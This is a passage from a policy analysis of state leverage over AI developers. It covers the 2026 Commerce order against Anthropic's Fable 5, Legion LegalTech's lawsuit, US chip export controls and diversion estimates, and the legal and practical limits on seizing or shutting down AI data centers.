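Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order in the meantime.

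Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and every other law the government might rely on. It also said that Fable 5's output is informational material, which the main US sanctions law protects from control. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, which Legion called "integral" to its platform.

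Legion called the harm to its business "existential". That claim is hard to accept at face value, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A court might have believed that Legion suffered some harm without agreeing that the harm was an emergency.

There is no public sign that the court has ruled. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts usually will not decide whether an order was lawful once it no longer affects anyone. They make exceptions when the government could easily do the same thing again. Lutnick explicitly reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would help Legion argue for an exception. So far, no judge has decided whether using a model can be an export.

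### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a milder response to the same risk. It directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and warns that it could miss important models if major developers decline to take part. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

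On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

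Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration issued the June order mainly to hurt Anthropic, a company it disliked. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and could not tell whether the cause was a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Two weeks later the government also restrained OpenAI, with which it had a much better relationship. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that the policy was general.

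That is probably right, but the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI received a request and delayed a full launch by about two weeks. Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution and had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Hostility may explain some of this difference, and timing may too, since the government could ask OpenAI to wait but had to act against Fable 5 after its release.

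Several critics call the result licensing in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Adam Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's consent meant little after what had happened to Anthropic. It concludes that the government now effectively sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), apparently by Ball, reaches the same conclusion from the political right. It especially objects that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration.

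The administration finished its framework in early August and was still keeping it secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

The administration replies that the framework is voluntary. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and the executive order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of leading models, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

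Officials' other statements undermine this reply. When the June order ended, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that don't follow the executive order's route, and that the industry now knows this. The review may be legally voluntary, but a developer that declines it has reason to fear an export control.

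A company with a normal licence knows what it had to do to get it and can usually appeal if the government takes it away. If the Miami Herald's source is right, Anthropic went through government testing, received approval and lost its product three days after release, so the review gives developers much less protection than "licensing" implies, even when they cooperate.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, went further than Kessler. In an interview that The Information reported on October 19, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. By then he was also vice chair of a White House task force on AI, responsible for the government's relationship with the leading developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on encryption exports and said the government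 had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

Michael used the June order as his example. He said the government found that someone had jailbroken the model, Anthropic refused to withdraw it, and within two hours the government put the company under export controls. Michael had been publicly hostile to Anthropic for months, and Anthropic describes the episode as a disagreement about a minor flaw. But his account fits the administration's earlier complaint that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's findings seriously.

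Michael's statement could also hurt the government in court. Congress created export controls to keep dangerous goods and technology from foreign adversaries, but Michael described them as a way to discipline American companies. Judge Lin relied partly on officials' own words when she found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so the next company to receive a letter will probably quote Michael.

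### Why Anthropic obeyed within hours

X defied Brazil's court for weeks, and Apple never wrote the software the FBI wanted. By Michael's account, Anthropic also refused when officials only asked, but it obeyed the formal order the same evening. The threat of prosecution explains much of why Anthropic complied, since it could not escape that threat by closing a local office, as X had tried to do in Brazil.

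Apple was in the same position in 2016, but the FBI had to persuade a judge before Apple had to do anything. The phone stayed locked while they argued, so the delay hurt the FBI. Lutnick's order didn't need a judge's approval and took effect at once. Delay would have hurt Anthropic instead, because its models would already have been off when any lawsuit began.

This can make it sensible to obey an order that is probably unlawful. In an invented case, a developer loses 1 unit for each day offline. Talks would take 18 days and end in commitments that add a loss of 5, for a total of 23. A lawsuit would take 23 days and has a 70% chance of success. If it fails, the developer must negotiate anyway, so the expected loss is 23 + 0.3 × 23, or about 30. Suing is better only if the court would rule within 16 days, or if a victory that discourages future orders is worth at least 10.

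The 23 days are the time between March 3, when Hegseth signed the designation in the Pentagon dispute, and March 26, when Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic would have won an injunction against the June order five days after Lutnick had withdrawn it. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, but many would hesitate when the government says that national security is at stake. The invented case also rests on the assumption that a developer must choose between suing and talking. Anthropic did both in the Pentagon dispute, so it could have sued in June to improve its bargaining position in the talks.

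A lawsuit might still have failed. Just Security argues that the courts would immediately block a permit system with no basis in statute, but Lutnick claimed to have one, which makes the question harder. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Any appeal in Legion's case would go to the D.C. Circuit, where two of three judges later read another security law broadly enough to uphold the Pentagon's designation.

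Even after a clear defeat, Commerce could have written a narrower order about foreign employees who handle the weights, or about users in China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that it could also publish a control on all models above some technical threshold. Such a rule would be easier to defend than a letter to one company, and developers would know in advance what they had to do.

This order was unusually easy to obey. The models were three days old, so few customers depended on them, and Anthropic still earned money from its older models. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale earlier that month, and a long fight with its own government could have scared off investors. The company called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon. An order from Lutnick to take every Claude model offline for months would have given Anthropic far stronger reasons to sue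 and its American customers far stronger reasons to complain.

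## How much power do controls on AI chips give a state?

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, lawyers could argue that using a model is not an export, but shipping AI chips abroad clearly is. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and these controls can hurt companies that have little to fear from having their services blocked. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that it had no plans for the Italian market, so Italy had little to threaten it with. The United States has leverage over DeepSeek even if DeepSeek has no interest in American users, because DeepSeek needs chips.

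### Why chips are a lever

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Very few companies make AI chips. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them, whereas anyone who learns an algorithm can pass it on. Governments can count chips and measure their performance. Training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

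Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to the research organization Epoch AI. All three companies are American. A developer also needs a huge number of chips. In early 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000. A Chinese developer that can't buy American chips has to rely mainly on China's own chipmakers. The biggest uncertainty about the controls is how fast those chipmakers can expand.

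Developers also have to keep buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a developer kept all its chips but could get no more, its share of the world's compute would fall by 70% in one year and by 91% in two.

Governments never had this kind of power over platforms. A social network runs mostly on ordinary servers that many companies sell, and it can keep the same ones for another year without losing its users. Brazil could seize X's money and cut off its Brazilian users, but X did not depend on a part that only a few foreign companies made.

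### What needs a licence

The US controls apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, of which China is the most important for AI. They also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license sales of some fairly powerful chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and anything weaker. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, used to refuse licenses for these chips by default and now decides case by case. The H200 exceeds the performance threshold for controls almost tenfold. It belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, but IFP, a think tank, notes that this generation still powers some of America's largest AI data centers.

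The law firm Pillsbury lists the conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also secure the chips and screen its customers to prevent others from using the chips over the internet without authorization.

Chinese companies could also get chips outside China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this left an opening for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, and that nobody knows how many chips they received over the following year. BIS (2026) closed the opening with guidance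 on May 31, arguing that the licence requirement for these companies predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed.

Chinese developers that were not allowed to buy Nvidia chips could still legally rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, which left rented computing capacity outside the export rules. A Malaysian company, for example, could import the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

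The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center if the sender knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Centers that already had Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

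The rule's legal basis looks stronger than that of the June order against Anthropic. Commerce regulates the chips, and the export rules already treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that can need a licence. Commerce therefore did not have to claim that a person in Shanghai who uses a computer in Malaysia has received an export. BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are more doubtful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls them "contestable".

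Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so one H200 counts for about 15,800 units and the threshold equals about 760 chips. That is enough for experiments and small models, but less than half a percent of the number of chips in Colossus. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked buildings.

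BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those social networks use to choose what people see. A Chinese social network can therefore keep renting any number of American chips abroad to rank videos, while a Chinese developer needs a licence to train a large model on them.

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Commerce's approach |
|---|---|---|
| H200 or weaker controlled chip to China | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
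| More powerful AI chip to China | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Advanced chips to a foreign data center that rents significant compute to Chinese companies | Yes, since November 2026 | Case by case |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, since November 2026, but US companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments | Depends on the buyer |
| Chips bought and used inside the United States | No | None |

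The last row shows a gap in the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How many chips get through?

On November 23, four days after the rental rule took effect, Commerce put Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to send these firms anything covered by US export rules, and Commerce refuses by default. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), Commerce listed the firms because of a "significant risk" that they are helping, or will help, advanced chips reach users who aren't allowed to have them. Commerce did not find that any of the seven had diverted a chip. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it follows all relevant laws,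 according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The listing is therefore good evidence that officials were worried about diversion, but weak evidence of how much took place. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the listing then stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. If those reports are right, a chipmaker that loses sales to the controls was able to slow their enforcement.

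Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Colossus used about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million chips of that kind, or fewer of the newer ones, which need more power each.

Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The mismatch shows that many servers take an indirect route, but it doesn't show that they contain restricted chips, because most kinds of server are legal to sell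 to China. Prices are better evidence of what the servers contain. Those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

Nanos and colleagues overstate the reliability of these statistics when they call them infallible. An average price can't identify the chip inside a server, and some of the expensive machines that reached China in 2026 may have contained H200s that Commerce had licensed. The private data the firm sells to subscribers may support the estimate better than the public figures do.

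Even so, what Sastry and colleagues call detectability has limits, and fewer than a million chips would be enough to show them. A satellite can find a large data center, but it can't show who has rented the machines inside. A government has to learn that from the operator's records, and an operator with an illegal customer has reason to falsify them.

### Who feels the pressure?

The United States has leverage over a Chinese developer only if the developer could get more chips by conceding something. So far Washington has mostly withheld chips in order to slow Chinese AI. It has not offered DeepSeek more chips in return for, say, safety tests, and a company has no reason to make concessions if it would be refused chips anyway. Washington bargains with Beijing instead, and the two governments can trade chips for other things. Case-by-case review helps US negotiators because officials can speed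 up or slow down licences without changing a rule.

Chip controls give the United States almost no leverage over its own developers. Anthropic rents most of its capacity from American cloud providers, and a chip that stays in the United States needs no export licence. That may be one reason Commerce controlled access to Anthropic's models in June. The controls matter more when a US developer builds abroad. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would use a large data center in Abu Dhabi, and the chips for such a project need US licences. But the November rule exempts US companies from the new requirement in the five listed countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

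American developers can even gain from the controls, which slow their Chinese rivals. Rhodium Group counts Anthropic among those who want tighter controls. A government could in principle reward a cooperative developer by tightening them, but it can't easily do so in a way that benefits OpenAI and not Anthropic.

Controls probably give the United States the most leverage over countries such as Malaysia, which want the chips for their own industries and can offer something in return. Washington wants these countries to police the companies on their territory. They lose some Chinese customers by doing so, but may lose the chips that serve everyone else if they refuse. The November rule lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. US companies are exempt, so Amazon or Microsoft can still equip a data center in Malaysia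 without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one.

The United States had tried offering chips on conditions before. In 2024 it created a scheme that let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". The Diffusion Rule would have extended this approach to most of the world. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule gave 18 allies almost unrestricted access and capped the number of chips that most other countries could buy. A country could raise its cap by reaching an understanding with the US government.

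Seven Republican senators objected that the caps would drive buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The objection will become stronger if China makes enough chips to export, but for now Chinese developers want more chips than they can get.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American developers could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while Alibaba needed most of its own just to serve customers.

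Developers have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, since it can excuse a weaker model and strengthen their case for government support. But the three statements agree, and DeepSeek admitted the shortage in a document meant to show how good its model was. All three came before Commerce relaxed its policy on the H200, so they aren't evidence of how severe the shortage is now, but they suggest that controls can hold a developer back without stopping it. DeepSeek and Alibaba kept releasing strong models, but with less compute for trying out new ideas.

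### Two futures for the controls

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, estimated how far the controls could widen the gap in AI compute between the United States and China. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In Rhodium's looser scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest US cloud providers. In the stricter one, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks either policy must start by closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes. The results for 2030 depend on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

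| US compute as a multiple of Chinese companies' compute | Looser controls | Stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows fast | 3 | 5 |

If Chinese chip production grows slowly, Chinese companies would have 20% as much compute as the United States in 2030 under looser controls and 6% under stricter ones. If it grows fast, they would have 33% under looser controls and 20% under stricter ones. Assuming US compute is the same in every case, stricter controls would reduce Chinese companies' compute by about 13 or 14% of the US total at either rate of growth.

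These numbers are national totals, so they do not directly compare the leading developers. Compute in the United States also serves banks, advertisers and foreign customers, and a Chinese developer might get a larger or smaller share of its country's total than Anthropic gets of America's. The forecast for 2030 assumes that a policy lasts for years, but US policy has changed direction several times since January 2025. Rhodium expects a messy outcome somewhere between the two scenarios.

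### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Their reasoning is sound, because a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to buy worse domestic ones, and without its purchases, domestic chipmakers have less money to improve their products.

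Rhodium's figures allow a rough estimate of what strict controls gain, which depends on whether the controls speed up Chinese production. China would probably expand production quickly under either strict or looser controls. Rhodium describes Beijing as already trying to do without American chips, and expects it to stay on that course even if Washington's policy is muddled. If so, strict controls would widen the gap in 2030 from threefold to fivefold. But if strict controls are the only reason that Chinese production grows fast instead of slowly, the gap would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would then gain nothing by 2030 and cost American companies years of sales.

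The argument also depends on which year matters most. In 2027 strict controls widen the gap from sevenfold to twelvefold, before new Chinese factories can make much difference. Anthropic and its allies think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and that whoever develops such AI first could gain a decisive lead, so they would accept a smaller advantage in 2030 in return for a large one in 2027. Huang's side expects AI to improve more gradually, which makes 2030 and later more important. Each side also favors the policy that suits its business, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

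The United States can also slow the growth of substitutes. The November rule makes it harder for chip designers from China and certain other countries to have advanced chips made abroad. The rule does not stop factories inside China from making them, but those factories need machines that come from only a few countries, which also control sales of the machines.

### How quickly do controls work?

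The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in an evening. Chip controls can't do that to a Chinese developer's models, because the chips the developer already owns keep working, and it keeps every model it has trained whatever happens to the chips.

A cutoff works much faster when a developer rents its chips. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year. If it owns them, a ban stops it from replacing 20,000 chips in the first year, but if it rents them all from American cloud providers, it can lose all 100,000 in a day. This is the best argument for Rhodium's looser scenario, in which the United States would give China more compute but could threaten to take it away. But Chinese companies would see the danger and would probably keep buying domestic chips as insurance. They would also train models on the rented chips before any cutoff.

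The November rule affected middlemen within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already ordered. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. Most of these companies had not been accused of anything, but they were avoiding a legal risk, much as private firms became nervous about Anthropic after the Pentagon's designation.

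Controls on AI chips act slowly, so a government has to keep them in place for them to work. Strict controls would take months to hold back a Chinese developer's next model and years to produce the gaps that Rhodium forecasts for 2030. In that time, a trade deal, an election or a chipmaker's lobbying can undo the controls.

### Retaliation

China controls most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Like AI chips, rare earths come from few suppliers and are hard to replace quickly.

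Both governments used their chokepoints in the fall of 2025. On September 30 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own at least half of, so that they could no longer buy through unlisted subsidiaries. In October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Within weeks Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American measure on hold until January 10, 2027. Until then, Commerce has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict, as it did with Megaspeed's.

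China got the United States to shelve an export control about six weeks after Washington issued it. By contrast, when Brazil blocked X, the United States did not impose a tariff until long after X had obeyed. A Chinese developer's home state can retaliate during a dispute, though in the export control case Beijing was defending its whole economy, not any one company.

Commerce released the November rule despite the threat of retaliation, a week after extending that suspension and days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the decision came from well above the export control agency. Washington may have judged that China would not risk the truce over rented chips, or it may have wanted something to trade at the meeting.

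Beijing can also retaliate by refusing to buy. If it tells Chinese companies to avoid the H200, Nvidia loses the sales and Washington can no longer gain anything by threatening to withdraw the licences. But the Chinese government would be harming its own companies to gain that independence, because Chinese developers would have even less compute.

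## Can a state seize or shut down an AI data center?

A state could switch off an AI developer's chips on its territory within a day, whereas export controls leave the developer's existing chips running. The platform disputes suggested that a state's hold on a company depends on the staff, money and affiliates within its reach. After X closed its Brazilian office, its service continued until internet providers blocked it, because the office did not run the network. By contrast, an AI developer's models run in its data centers, which are far too big to move.

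### One site in Indiana

Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns, in a data center that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the data center's cost so far at $39.3 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The computing equipment alone can draw 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, owns the only larger data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts.

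Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. It says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle probably has between 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

Anthropic could not quickly replace the New Carlisle data center. Crews began clearing the land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings started running in June 2025. Other large sites take up to 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Losing New Carlisle would probably force Anthropic to limit customers' use and delay its next model, but it would not take Claude offline. Epoch AI lists four sites that only Anthropic uses, and New Carlisle has a little under half of their combined computing power. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 and rents capacity from Google.

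### Which states have something to seize?

Few governments have an AI data center on their territory. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centers that a provider offers to customers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these were in 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough to train models, while the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa was the only African one.

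| | Regions with AI chips on its territory | Regions with AI chips that its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (territory) or Europe (companies) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |

The zero partly reflects the choice of providers, since the study included none from elsewhere. It also left out data centers that developers build for themselves. As the OECD warns about its own similar count, a provider's list shows which chips customers can rent in a place but not how many there are. China has almost as many regions as the United States, but Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

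Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control a state can have: hosting the data centers, being home to the companies that own them, and being home to the companies that design the chips. Most host states have only the first. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48% of them by value, and 56% of those with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. Still, if a host state sent police into one of these data centers, the operator would often be a company that is also subject to the US government's authority.

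For most host states, seizing a data center is a weak threat against a leading developer, because the machines there mainly serve local customers and the developer could serve those customers from abroad.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) may become the main exception. G42, an Emirati company, owns the site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. Epoch AI expects the site to have the computing power of about 2 million H100s by 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. The UAE could shut it down by ordering G42 to do so. But most of the chips have yet to arrive, and the United States could still withhold them.

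### Ways to stop a data center

The most obvious method is to cut the power. This works on a site that depends on the public grid, once its backup generators run out of fuel. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to let the grid operator disconnect them in a power emergency. But Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the developers of the largest proposed AI sites intend to generate their own power off the grid. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States will use their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. To shut down one of those sites, a government would have to cut off the gas or withdraw the permit to burn it.

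Permits give officials more control over future buildings than over finished ones. Amazon plans 14 more buildings at New Carlisle, which would bring the site to 1,925 megawatts in 2028, and the project needs an air quality permit for them. If officials refused it, Anthropic would lose capacity it is counting on, but the 18 existing buildings would keep running. Local officials may also not want to refuse a permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its first Memphis site for about a year before the county gave it a permit in July 2025.

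A court can order an operator to stop if the operator has broken the law. In the United States, this usually takes months, and the operator can appeal. Where judges act faster, a court order may be the best tool a state has. In Brazil, for example, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had X blocked within days.

Governments can also take control of a site in an emergency, or expropriate it, meaning take ownership. Lawful expropriation is expensive. The US Constitution requires "just compensation", and many investment treaties require something similar for foreign owners. Compensation for New Carlisle could be tens of billions of dollars, so a government that only wanted to stop Claude would look for a cheaper way.

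### Truman and the steel mills

The 1952 Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* would be an obstacle for a US president who wanted to seize a data center. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the court ruled 6-3 that Truman had no power to do so. No law authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in labor disputes.

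Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants. The president therefore needs a statute and cannot rely on national security alone, but the existing statutes fit data centers badly.

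- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes from abroad. It allows outright confiscation only in connection with an armed attack or hostilities, and only from foreigners. It would be little use against an American company's building in Indiana.
- Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a war, or the threat of one, close or take over facilities for "wire communication". The courts have not settled whether that includes a data center.
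- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 may be the closest fit. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. The government would have to persuade a judge that a model's answers are "articles or materials".
- The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might force a data center to do the government's work first. Its separate power to requisition property expired in 1953.

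A president who only wants to take a model away from its users has little need for these laws, since Lutnick did that with a letter in June 2026. Seizure makes more sense for a government that wants to use the machines itself.

### What would the state get?

The state would get valuable chips, but their usefulness would depend on who runs them. Epoch AI believes that the New Carlisle data center runs on Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designed and supports with its own software. Engineers who know only Nvidia's chips would need time to learn to use Trainium2 well.

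A state that seizes a data center might not get a working model, because the developer can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key somewhere else. The chips need the decrypted weights while they run, so experts with access to running machines might be able to extract them. But the memory holding the decrypted weights empties when the power goes off, so a government that starts by cutting the electricity may lose its best chance of obtaining them. The developer need not lose the model, since it can keep copies in other places.

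The site would also need people to run it. Sawyer left the steel companies' managers in place and told the presidents to keep running the mills for the government. A government could give a data center's staff the same instruction, but the people who train the models mostly work elsewhere and could resign.

Even a well-run site would soon fall behind. Chips fail, and outside the United States the replacements would usually need an American licence. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says it is hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, a state that seized the world's largest data center and could not expand it would, a year later, have less than a third of the computing power of the new largest site.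 It would also be running an old model, because the developer would be very unlikely to send it a new one.

### The Dutch and Nexperia

The Netherlands tried something close to a seizure in 2025, though the company was a chipmaker, not an AI developer. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. On September 30 the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. His order barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives "serious governance shortcomings" as the reason and says the aim was to keep the chips available in an emergency.

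The Dutch state did not take ownership of Nexperia, but a Dutch court later suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and put an independent administrator in charge of Wingtech's voting rights.

China's commerce ministry responded within days. On October 4 it banned Nexperia's Chinese branch and subcontractors from exporting certain products, according to Nexperia. Nexperia makes wafers, the discs that carry unfinished chips, in Europe, but had been sending most of them to a plant in Dongguan for assembly and testing. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70% of shipments had come from that plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The Dutch order, which was meant to protect the supply of chips, led to a shortage.

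The Netherlands suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls this a constructive step in return for Chinese measures to restore supplies. China had made the Dutch government back down, but the court's measures stayed in force and the company remained split.

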